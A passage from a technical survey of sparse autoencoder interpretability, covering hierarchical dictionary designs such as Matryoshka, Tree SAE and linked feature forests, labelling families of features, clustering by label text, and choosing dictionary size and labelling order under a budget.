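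A hedged parent can still fire on the right inputs, so its label may score well. The distortion matters more for steering, because adding the parent's direction would also push the model slightly toward the most common child.

### Trees in which a child needs its parent

Matryoshka dictionaries contain no links between features, so an analyst who wants to group features into families still has to search for them, for instance by counting how often features fire together. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build the links into the design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each feature of an ordinary top-k dictionary has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 children, which the autoencoder uses only when the parent fires, and at most one child per parent can fire. The reconstruction adds the child's contribution to the parent's, so "corgi" becomes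 "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed better than an ordinary dictionary with the same number of top-level features, and it had less absorption. The comparison gives the new design an advantage, because each of the 32 active parents can also activate one child, for up to 64 active features. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token in each language. For English and French, the two sets differed by an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary dictionary, so the parents are somewhat less tied to one language.

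*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows deeper trees and lets training decide how many children each parent gets. The paper first describes a problem with the usual method of finding families by co-firing. In one of the paper's dictionaries, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly wherever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so it was mistaken for the political feature's parent. Raising the co-firing threshold wouldn't help, because the overlap was complete.

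They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to recognize the tokens where the child fires, and take the probe's direction, $d_c^*$, as the true direction of the child's concept. With $d_p$ and $d_c$ as the decoder directions of the parent and child, the score is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

The score is high only if both features help to reconstruct the child's concept. The political feature scores low because the direction for times contributes little to it. Direction alone isn't enough either, because a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the real parent did.

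Tree SAE tries to satisfy both conditions during training. The version with four levels has 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 features.

1. Each feature below the first level has one parent at any higher level, or hangs from an imaginary root. If its parent is silent, its activation is set to zero, so a feature deep in the tree fires only when all its ancestors do.
2. Each level has its own sparsity limit. With 32 active features in total, the limits are 21, 5, 4 and 2, which Cao and colleagues copied from the averages in a Matryoshka dictionary.
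3. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first level alone, the first two levels, and so on, as in a Matryoshka dictionary. The parent therefore has to reconstruct part of the child's inputs by itself.
4. Every few thousand steps, the algorithm gives dead children new parents.

The last step assigns children to parents using each parent's accumulated reconstruction error divided by its number of children. Suppose two parents have errors of 12 and 5, and there are three children to place. The first two go to the first parent, which gives each a share of 6. The third goes to the second parent, where its share is 5, because it would be only 4 under the first. The algorithm places children where there is error left to reduce, without comparing meanings. A child's meaning develops from the inputs on which its parent fires.

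Cao and colleagues tested Tree SAE on GPT-2 with 24,576 features. To measure hierarchy, they sampled 100 parents and counted how many of their children met a strict version of the second condition, in which the parent's and child's decoder directions both had to be among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than Matryoshka or top-k dictionaries. This held even when they ignored the built-in links and searched for families by co-firing, although the built-in links were slightly more accurate. Its absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka dictionaries, and its reconstruction was better. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time.

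Cao and colleagues chose the loss to promote the property that the hierarchy test measures, so the test isn't independent of the design. They also report that some built-in links still fail the test and that Tree SAE has more dead features than other designs. The gate causes the extra dead features, because a child feature is rarely trained if its parent is rarely active.

### A forest of linked dictionaries

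*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) takes a less strict approach. It trains four complete dictionaries together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and learns links from each dictionary to the next. Each dictionary reconstructs the input by itself with about 50 active features. A child feature is a more specific replacement for its parent, as in feature splitting, whereas in Tree SAE it adds detail to a parent that is still active.

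Training alternates between the features and the links. After every 5,000 steps, each feature chooses the most similar feature in the next smaller dictionary as its parent, but the 20% with the weakest matches get none. Between these updates, two mechanisms tie the families together. The first is an extra loss for each parent $p$ with children $C_p$:

$$\Big\lVert f_p(x)\,d_p - \sum_{c \in C_p} f_c(x)\,d_c \Big\rVert_2^2$$

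This loss is small when the children together contribute what the parent does. The second mechanism replaces about 5% of the parents, chosen at random, with the sum of their children when computing the reconstruction.

Luo and colleagues made the most direct comparison between imposed and discovered hierarchies. As a baseline, they trained four separate dictionaries of the same sizes and then linked them by the same similarity rule.

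| Model and layer | Parent fires when child does: joint training | Parent fires when child does: linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% |

On Gemma, most of the hierarchy appeared without joint training, which added 7 to 11 percentage points. The rates are much higher than chance, since even in the smallest dictionary the average feature fires on only 2.4% of tokens. A language model also judged 5,000 pairs of features from their strongest examples, and it accepted more of the jointly trained links as real matches between a concept and a narrower one.

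Reconstruction hardly changed. Joint training reduced absorption from 0.16 to 0.08 in the largest dictionary but made no improvement in the smallest, which had little absorption to begin with.

### What each design gives an analyst

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) is designed to produce cleaner features, but it doesn't order them or arrange them in a tree. It trains a second autoencoder on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues did, but uses it during training to penalize directions that are easy to build from shared parts. In GPT-2 large, this separated a feature for the word "too" into one for "excessively" and one for "also". Label scores rose by 7.6%, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* (Li and Ren) divides the features into five groups with progressively weaker sparsity penalties,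 which also separates levels without linking them.

| Design | What the analyst gets | Can a child fire without its parent? | Parents per feature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Groups ordered from general to specific | Yes, there are no links | Any number, found afterwards | Hedging in the early features |
| Muchane and colleagues | A tree with two levels | No | One | Every parent has the same number of children |
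| Tree SAE | A tree with several levels | No | One or none | More dead features |
| Feature forest | Links between four dictionaries | Yes, about a quarter of the time in Gemma | One or none | Links are weak in some models |
| MetaSAE | Neither | There are no links | Any number, found afterwards | Higher reconstruction error |

The Matryoshka order is probably enough for someone who wants to read general features first, and it imposes the least structure. With a tree, the analyst doesn't have to search for families of features, but the links need different evidence from those found by counting how often features fire together. In an ordinary dictionary, a parent firing on 95% of a child's inputs is evidence that the two are related. Tree SAE forces the parent to fire on 100% of them, so the analyst has to use examples or a probe to check whether the features are related in meaning.

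### Known hierarchies and concepts with two parents

Data with a known structure provide the clearest test of an imposed hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues generated data from a tree of 20 artificial features in which each child appeared only with its parent. An ordinary dictionary absorbed the parents into their children, while the Matryoshka dictionary recovered nearly the correct direction for every feature. This shows that the method works when the data have the structure it assumes.

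Matryoshka dictionaries lost their advantage on language models trained only on chess or Othello moves, where researchers know which facts about the board a dictionary should represent. They matched the other designs at low L0 and did slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the high L0 values were unrealistic for such small models. Many facts about a board also aren't nested, so a method that favors hierarchy helps less.

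In a harder artificial test, Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, packed 256 features into 64 dimensions and made some of them fire only with a parent. None of 200 ordinary L1 dictionaries recovered the full set, even though their reconstructions were nearly perfect. They did no better on data without a hierarchy, so hierarchy wasn't the main obstacle. Plascencia leaves open whether hierarchical designs would do better. They may not, because a hierarchy can only organize features that the dictionary has found.

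For real language models, researchers have mostly evaluated the trees with automatic judges and probes rather than against an established taxonomy. The examples suggest that the links between parents and children represent several kinds of relationship. For instance, Muchane and colleagues found a "Bay Area" parent with a "Stanford" child, which links a place to something located there rather than a category to one of its members.

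"Stanford" also belongs under "universities", and a tree can't represent both well. Suppose Stanford comes up on 1,000 tokens, and "Bay Area" fires on 600 of them and "universities" on 700. In Tree SAE, a Stanford feature under "Bay Area" can fire on at most 600 tokens. A second Stanford feature, elsewhere in the tree or at the root, has to cover the rest. Either way, the family is incomplete, and the density of the feature under "Bay Area" makes Stanford look 40% rarer than it is.

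The feature forest has no gate, so its Stanford feature could fire on all 1,000 tokens. But its extra loss is lower when the children of "universities" add up to their parent, and the Stanford feature isn't one of those children. The loss therefore slightly discourages "universities" from firing on Stanford, which would be a new form of absorption. Luo and colleagues don't test for this.

When Bussmann and colleagues drew family trees for ordinary dictionaries of increasing size, many features had several likely parents. They kept only the strongest link for each feature to make the drawings readable, and warn that this hides some of the structure. Matryoshka dictionaries avoid this problem because they don't assign parents.

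### Levels the model may not have

A more basic objection is that the researcher chooses the levels, so finding them in the dictionary isn't evidence that the language model has them. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka dictionaries with three, five and ten groups. Adding groups reduced absorption but worsened the language model's predictions. No number stood out as the natural one, and they chose five as a compromise.

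Forcing every feature into the hierarchy also makes the hierarchy less accurate. Luo and colleagues used child features to predict which parents should fire, and counted the errors on each input. The average was 21.3 errors when 20% of features had no parent, 24.0 when every feature had one, and 22.8 when each parent was limited to two children. Some features evidently fit poorly in a tree, but the 20% was set in advance, so it isn't an estimate of how many do.

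The result for Qwen3-4B is stronger evidence for the objection. Even after training had pulled parents and children together, the parent was inactive on 65% of the inputs where its child fired. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether such mismatches come from their method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

The lower absorption in dictionaries with an imposed hierarchy is hard to explain as an artifact of the training objective, because none of the losses involve first letters. The general features were apparently real, and ordinary training had damaged them. Imposing a hierarchy may not be the only remedy, since allowing more features to fire at once was sufficient in Peng and colleagues' text-embedding dictionaries. A useful control would be to train a tree-shaped dictionary on data without any hierarchy and count how many convincing families appear.

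### Public dictionaries with a nested design

Matryoshka training is the hierarchical design that analysts are most likely to encounter. Google DeepMind (2025) used it for Gemma Scope 2. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* lists sparse autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A smaller release, *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Its first groups are narrower than those of Bussmann and colleagues, to make the most frequent features easier to study. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides code for a nested design for CLIP, an image and text model.

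Before using the order of features in a released dictionary, an analyst should look up the prefix sizes and compare firing densities between groups. With fixed prefixes, the loss treats all the features in a group alike, so there is no reason to expect feature 10 to be more general than feature 2,000 if both are in the first group. If the features in a later group fire about as often as those in an earlier one, the group's position is weak evidence of how specific its features are.

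## Labelling a whole family at once

An analyst who has found a family of features can write one label for the group and apply it to each member, instead of describing every feature from scratch. Whether this saves work depends on how well the shared label predicts when individual members fire and how many members the analyst has to check.

### From member labels to a family label

The procedure extends the usual loop of writing and scoring labels for single features:

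1. Collect the members' labels, and take an equal number of firing examples from each child.
2. Have a language model write one short label for what the members have in common.
3. Give a second model the label and some new inputs, and have it predict on which of them at least one member fires. The accuracy of these predictions is the family's label score.
4. Let every member inherit the family label, and add only what distinguishes it from its siblings.

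The equal numbers in the first step keep the rarer children from being underrepresented. Suppose three children fire 500, 100 and 50 times. A random sample of 20 firings would include about 15 from the first child and only one or two from the third, so a label that ignored the third would still fit nearly all of the sample.

In the last step, a child feature's examples are best compared with those of its siblings. For a child of the "Machine Learning" family, this could give the label "machine learning: generative adversarial networks", whereas a comparison with random astrophysics abstracts would only give "machine learning".

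### How well family labels score

O'Neill and colleagues tested a version of this on their text-embedding dictionaries. GPT-4o wrote each family's label from the members' labels alone, then predicted which abstracts would activate the family, using strongly activating examples from across the children.

| Corpus | Features | Median F1 | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
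| | 6,144 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| | 9,216 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| | 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| | 9,216 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look. If half of the test abstracts activated the family, as in the team's test for single features, a scorer that always answered yes would get a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

The correlations are more informative because the team included only features whose own labels scored at least 0.8 on both measures. The median family label therefore had a lower correlation than any of its members' labels. A weaker scorer can't explain the drop, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored the single features.

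This admission rule also undermines the claim that family labels save effort. The team had already written and scored a label for every feature before writing any family labels, so the family labels were extra work. The experiment shows that one label can often summarize several good ones, but not that it can replace labels that haven't been written. Even among the admitted features, the lowest-scoring families seemed mostly spurious.

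Labels were slightly better for families whose parent fired with the children much more often than the children fired with each other. The rank correlation was only 0.22, which is too weak to use for deciding which families to trust.

### Turning a family down or up

O'Neill and colleagues also used families to adjust literature searches, with 50 real queries from each field. For single features, they set one active feature in the query's embedding to zero, raised an inactive one, and retrieved ten papers again. A language model compared the old and new results and chose which of five features had changed. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the old and new queries, editing features worked about 20% better than having a language model rewrite the query's text.

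For families, they changed all the members by the same amount and offered the family label as one of the options. Accuracy was similar to that for single features, but the method beat rewriting only when they turned the family down. They suggest that turning a family down thoroughly removes a group of related concepts, while a query can involve a general concept without all of its specific forms.

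The arithmetic supports this explanation. Turning a family down affects only the members already active in the query, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. But turning up the "Machine Learning" family adds Gaussian processes, regression and adversarial networks to a query that may concern none of them. So a family label is a better guide to what a search should exclude than to what it should add.

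### Clustering by label text

Another approach ignores firing data and groups features by the wording of their labels. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a browsing tool that does this for language-model dictionaries of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope. The tool uses a text-embedding model to turn each label, written by GPT-4o-mini, into a vector, then clusters the vectors by Ward linkage.

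Ward linkage starts with every feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. If they have $a$ and $b$ members and their centers are a distance $D$ apart, the increase in the sum of squared distances is

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,D^2$$

Merging two clusters of 100 adds $50D^2$, while adding a single feature to a cluster of 100 adds about $D^2$. The method therefore tends not to merge large clusters, which keeps cluster sizes fairly even.

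ConceptViz shows the results at 10, 30 and 90 clusters, which average 1,638, 546 and 182 features respectively. Even at 90 clusters, the average is far larger than the families of five to seven features in the abstracts, so the clusters work better as regions of a map than as groups that share a precise label.

The tool names each cluster with five words. It scores a word by multiplying its share of the text in the cluster's labels by the logarithm of the ratio of all clusters to clusters that use the word. With 90 clusters, a word that makes up 2% of the text and appears in three clusters scores 0.068, while one that makes up 5% but appears in 80 clusters scores only 0.006. The names therefore tend to describe what distinguishes a cluster from the others, which may apply to only a minority of its members.

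Li and colleagues tested the tool with 12 computer science students who had all worked on language models. The students spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to negative emotions and 20 minutes exploring a topic of their choice. They rated the map of clusters 4.5 out of 5 for helping them understand how features are distributed, and the overall workflow 4.67. One student said that the map didn't always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The study measured satisfaction and didn't compare the tool with another, so it supports using the clusters for browsing but gives little evidence that features in the same cluster behave alike.

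### Asking a language model to form the groups

A language model can also group features directly from their examples. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) tests this on feature circuits, which are graphs of the features that contribute to a model's prediction on one prompt. These features come from many layers, so the groups aren't parent–child families within one dictionary.

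Their prompt gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the text on which each feature fired and the next tokens it promoted or suppressed. The model had to write a one-sentence description of each feature and sort all the features into a fixed number of groups.

The researchers' own method represents each feature by the model activations on the tokens where the feature fires most strongly, rather than by a description, and gives more weight to stronger firings. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of activations into the other. Standard clustering then groups the features using these distances.

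To compare methods, they took six features from each group and had a judge model write a shared label from three of them. They mixed the other three with three features from elsewhere, and the judge used the label to pick out the group's members. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives results for 200 circuits of 50 features, each divided into five groups.

| Grouping method | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 |
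|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 60% | 69% |
| Language model | 58% | 65% |
| Distance between scaled decoder vectors | 55% | 56% |
| Decoder cosine | 52% | 69% |

The 90% intervals for optimal transport and the language model overlap on both models, so it is uncertain whether optimal transport is better. With 200 features, the examples no longer fit into the language model's context window, so the researchers couldn't run that method.

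Hiding some members is the right test for an analyst who wants to save effort, because it measures whether a label written from a few members applies to the unread ones. On Gemma, the language model's groups did only eight points better than guessing, perhaps partly because every feature had to go in a group. The prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) allows features to stay ungrouped and asks for two narrow groups over one vague one, since a later step can merge groups but can't easily recover a lost distinction. It also excludes grammatical patterns, which a general inventory of features should include.

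Other methods rely less on wording. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names features by their behavior on prompts written for the purpose, then groups those with the same name and role. It then suppresses the group for one entity and strengthens the group for another to test whether the model's answer changes to match. *ADAG* (2026) averages how strongly each input token contributes to the features in a group and has a model describe the average. This avoids copying mistakes from member labels, but the average can hide an unusual member.

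### When similar wording joins different features

Short labels leave out details that separate one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines labels that experts wrote by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Most distinct labels apply to only a few features, but most features share their label with many others. The experts added notes to 70 features, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "sometimes", which clustering by label text alone would lose.

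A short description such as "addition problems" fits many arithmetic features in Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Cao, Do and Thai recorded which of 100 sums of two single digits each feature fired on. One feature might fire only when the first number is 5, which appears as a single row in a grid of the sums. Ten volunteers compared matches for 100 such features without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred the optimal-transport matches to those a language model had chosen from written descriptions.

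Label scores may not show that two features with the same label activate differently. The astrophysics and computer-science dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues each have a feature labeled "Artificial Neural Networks", but the similarity between the two features' activations is only 0.02. Giving the astrophysics feature the computer-science feature's label changed neither its F1 nor its correlation, though each score is based on only six abstracts.

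Clustering by label text can also separate features that fire together. In ConceptViz, three features that fired on names such as Superman and Batman were in clusters named for technical, medical and scientific terms. One of them fired on so many unrelated things that no label would have put it in a suitable cluster. An analyst can use label clusters to find candidates, but should check that the features fire together before treating them as a family.

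### When family labels save work

The time saved depends mainly on how many features belong to families and how many members need checking. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, and 40% of them belong to 1,092 families of six. That 40% is close to the highest share of features in well-labeled families that O'Neill and colleagues found. Suppose labeling a single feature takes five minutes, labeling a family takes ten, and checking one member takes two, including noting what distinguishes it. Suppose also that the family label has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong for each member, and that any member it doesn't fit needs its own label.

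Labeling the six features separately takes 30 minutes, or 1,365 hours for the whole dictionary. With $c$ checks, the expected time per family is

$$10 + 2c + (0.1 \times 5)\,c = 10 + 2.5c \text{ minutes}$$

| Members checked per family | Minutes per family | Hours saved in total | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 364 | 655 |
| Two | 15 | 273 | 437 |
| All six | 25 | 91 | 0 |

Checking two members saves 20% of the total work, and checking all six saves 7%. If the analyst labels all six separately after finding one wrong member, checking all six takes about 110 hours longer than never using families. Small families save less, and labelling a family of three with two checks takes as long as labelling its members separately. Even if family labels took no time and were always right, they could save only 40% in this example, because the other features aren't in families.

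Labelling features one at a time costs little when a language model does it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) measured the cost of labelling 26 features with GPT-4o-mini. A label written in one attempt cost $0.0002 and took 7.4 seconds, while one that an agent tested and revised over four rounds cost $0.0061 and took 176 seconds. Labelling all 16,384 features would therefore cost about $3 with the first method or $100 with the second. Family labels would save little money, so they are mainly worth having when people must read the results.

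How much the extra testing improves a typical label is less clear. Each original label was compared with four revisions, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Individual cases are better evidence. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and testing showed that the label should also have specified informal French.

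### Checking what the members inherit

A family label can score well even when it is too broad to predict any particular member. In the earlier co-firing example, a label that perfectly predicted the parent would have 95% recall but only 19% precision for child A, giving an F1 of 0.32. On a test with equal numbers of firing inputs and randomly chosen silent ones, its F1 would be about 0.97, because few random inputs belong to the family. The silent examples should instead be inputs that activate the child's siblings but not the child. On that test, the family label should predict the child's firing only when it includes the distinction added for that child.

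The scoring instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) penalize vague terms such as "things" or "context words", and lists whose items don't describe a single property. An analyst can apply the same rule to family labels, since a label that lists unrelated topics often means the family should be split.

A child that the label doesn't fit is harder to notice, because the family's overall score can stay high. If a label covers five of six equally sampled children perfectly and misses the sixth, its recall is 83% and its F1 is 0.91. The analyst should therefore score each child separately. A first check that takes less compute is to average the embeddings of each child's strongest inputs and look for a child whose average is unlike its siblings'. Grandien and colleagues use this comparison to measure how coherent a family is, though they tested it on image data.

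Firing with the parent isn't enough to show that a child belongs, so the analyst can also apply the probe test from Tree SAE. When Cao and colleagues used it on three candidate children of one parent, two scored high and the third much lower.

The analyst should check the parent separately, because absorption can stop it from firing on cases that the family label correctly covers. For each child, the analyst should count the inputs on which the child fires without the parent, read some of them, and list any real exceptions in the parent's label. To detect partial absorption, Grandien and colleagues take the inputs on which at least one child fires and correlate the parent's activation with the strongest child's. A negative correlation would suggest that strong children are suppressing the parent. It also helps to read some inputs on which the parent fires alone.

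A mistake in the family label spreads to every member. If 10% of the family labels in the worked example were entirely wrong, 109 mistakes would produce about 655 wrong labels. These are easier to find than scattered errors, because checking one member of each family would expose them all. Checking a fixed number of members gives a more precise estimate of the error rate when they come from more families. If 100 members from 100 random families all pass, the share of entirely wrong family labels is probably below 3%. If the 100 members come from only 17 families, that bound rises to about 16%.

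The members' labels may contain the same mistake, especially if one model wrote them all from similar examples. For a partly independent check, the analyst can have a model write a second family label from the passages without seeing the existing labels. If the two family labels disagree, the analyst can test the difference, for instance with troubleshooting advice in both English and French. Marking each label as inherited or individually checked also helps the analyst find every member that needs a later correction.

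## Choosing the level of detail and the order of work

After finding families of features, an analyst has to decide in how much detail to describe them and which to label first. Both decisions depend on what the labels are for. A general inventory of a model's features needs different labels from an investigation into why the model approves fraudulent payments.

### Starting with a small dictionary

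Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2023 that analysts use a small dictionary to learn the broad categories of a model's behavior, then a larger one to study the details. They expected this to suit large models, which should have very many features. One of their own larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. An analyst who started with that dictionary could read dozens of these features before noticing that they were variations of one feature.

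Reading a small dictionary first can save a lot of time by narrowing down which features to read in a larger one. At five minutes per feature, reading 512 features takes 43 hours and reading 16,384 takes 1,365. If a tenth of the 512 features deserve a closer look, and each corresponds to 32 features in the larger dictionary, reading all 512 and then the corresponding features takes about 180 hours. The small dictionary may lack some concepts altogether, so features in the larger one that have no ancestor need to be checked separately.

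Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task, but they say their methods don't show which size a given task needs. An analyst with labeled examples can test each size directly. For instance, the analyst can find the single feature in each dictionary that best separates fraudulent from ordinary payments, then choose the smallest dictionary beyond which accuracy stops improving.

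### The shortest total description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a criterion that doesn't require a task. Suppose we want to send a model's activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active feature, we have to say which of the $D$ features it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and how strongly it fires, which takes $B$ bits. The description length per token is therefore at most about

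$$DL \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one that lets you describe the activations in the fewest bits. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features, but identifying each one takes more bits.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation vector would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula specifies, gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary dictionary still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin, and its reconstruction is approximate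 while the other two are exact.

The same formula shows when doubling the dictionary is worthwhile. With 50,000 features, each active feature takes 22.6 bits to describe instead of 21.6. The description gets shorter only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or below at the same error.

The full method has five steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable reconstruction error.
2. Train several dictionaries that meet it, with different sizes and L0 values.
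3. Round the activations as coarsely as the error limit allows, which gives the number of bits per activation.
4. Calculate the description length from how often each feature takes each rounded value.
5. Choose the dictionary with the shortest description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned dots and small fragments, while very wide ones with few active features learned nearly whole digits from the training set. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. The description started to get longer at about the width where dead features started to become more common. If that also holds for language models, a rising number of dead features would be an easy way to tell that a dictionary is too wide, but the researchers didn't test the connection systematically.

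Description length also gives a criterion for when a split is worthwhile. Suppose two on/off concepts are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one feature for each concept, or three features that never fire together: one for each concept alone and one for both together. Encoding whether a feature with density $p$ is on takes $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average.

| How often the concepts appear together | L0 with two features | L0 with three | Bits with two features | Bits with three |
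|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs, as expected by chance | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so a criterion based on sparsity alone would always favor it. Splitting shortens the description only when the combination is common enough to justify its own feature.

The main drawback is the compute needed to train many dictionaries to the same error. The evidence from experiments on digits also doesn't show that the shortest description of a language model's activations would be the most useful. The criterion gives a bit about punctuation the same weight as a bit about fraud.

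### Reading every level from one large dictionary

If broad features reappear in large dictionaries, an analyst may not need a small dictionary and could instead move between levels of one large dictionary by following its parent–child links. Peng and colleagues tested three hierarchies in text-embedding models, based on word beginnings, geography and biological species. Dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features recovered the known concepts best at every level of each hierarchy.

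That would avoid matching features across training runs, but it makes the broad features harder to find, because they are scattered among tens of thousands of narrow ones. It also depends on allowing enough features to fire at once, and nobody has yet confirmed the result on language-model activations.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that in language models, the features of larger sparse autoencoders are less sensitive on average. They define a feature's sensitivity as the share of texts similar to its known examples on which it fires. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which the feature fires, asked for 10 new ones of the same kind, and counted how many of those made it fire. They didn't use a label for the feature, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

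In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million, so the average feature in the largest dictionaries misses about twice as many of the texts it should fire on. Tian and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for firing density, and they found it in all seven kinds of dictionary they tested, including Matryoshka dictionaries. For a given size, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

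Human judges supported the measure. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to fire a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. But the averages cover only features that had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and still fired when the researchers shortened those examples. These conditions excluded 51% of features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest, so the result is weak evidence about rare features or those that need a long context.

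A feature with a good label can still have low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9 in one of the million-feature dictionaries, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. Density didn't help find them, since its correlation with sensitivity was only −0.06.

The two studies are compatible because Peng and colleagues looked for at least one feature that matches each known concept, whereas Tian and colleagues averaged over many features. A large dictionary could contain a reliable feature for "music" and thousands of unreliable ones for particular songs. To detect a broad concept, it is safer to use a feature from a smaller dictionary, or to count a whole family of features as firing when any member fires. The large dictionary is more useful for seeing which distinctions the model makes.

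### When to stop opening a family

A practical rule is to keep examining a family's children separately while they differ in their effects on the model's output or their relevance to the task, and to stop when they differ only in the wording of their labels. For example, one label is enough for two children labeled "legal documents" and "texts about law" if they fire in the same places and promote the same next tokens.

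The obvious way to compare two features' effects, correlating how much each raises or lowers every possible next token, can fail badly. Bricken and colleagues found two features, from separately trained models, that both fire on the abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations and predict the period that follows. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the full vocabulary are negatively correlated, because the effects on every token except the period are noise. The researchers got a better comparison by multiplying each activation by the feature's effect on the token that actually came next.

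The three base64 features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text, show how the rule works.

- Someone who wants to know whether a prompt contains base64 can stop at the family label.
- Someone looking for readable messages hidden in base64 should label the encoded-text feature separately. The other two can share a label.
- Someone studying how the model continues a base64 string needs all three, because their predictions differ.

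The rule gives a different answer for each task, as it should. Without a task, it may never give the analyst a reason to stop, because even the narrow features for "the" in mathematical writing differ slightly in their effects. The analyst then also needs a minimum difference in effects, or a fixed budget.

### Spending a budget of 500 labels

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. An analyst has a dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 64 and enough time to label 500 features one by one, which is about 42 hours at five minutes each. The features fall into four groups:

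| Group | Features | Density of each | Firings per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Common | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 0.4% | 20 |
| Rare | 10,284 | 0.039% | 4 |

Each common feature is the parent of five medium ones, which gives 1,000 families of six. The analyst wants to find features related to a harmful behavior. There are 40 of them, of which two are common, eight are medium and 30 are rare.

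An analyst who ranks by density sets aside the dense features, which would otherwise take a fifth of the available time, and labels 500 of the common ones. Ranking by family coverage means labeling whole families and checking two members of each. This takes 15 minutes per family, as in the earlier example of family labels, so the analyst can label 166 families, or 996 features, in the same time. About 66 of those features would have wrong labels.

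To rank by relevance, the analyst compares how often each feature fires on examples of the harmful behavior and on similar harmless texts, then labels the 500 with the largest differences. Suppose these 500 include 32 of the 40 relevant features, and their density is average for non-dense features.

| Ranking | Features labeled | Share of firings covered, without dense features | Relevant features found |
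|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 500 | 23% | 1 |
| Family coverage | 996 | 15% | About 2 |
| Relevance to the task | 500 | 3% | 32 |

Ranking by density is best for describing what is active on ordinary text, and ranking by family coverage describes the most features. Neither helps much with finding the harmful behavior. The figure of 32 is an assumption, and a poor set of comparison texts could make it far lower, but ranking by relevance would still do better than the other two if it found only five.

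### Why frequency is not importance

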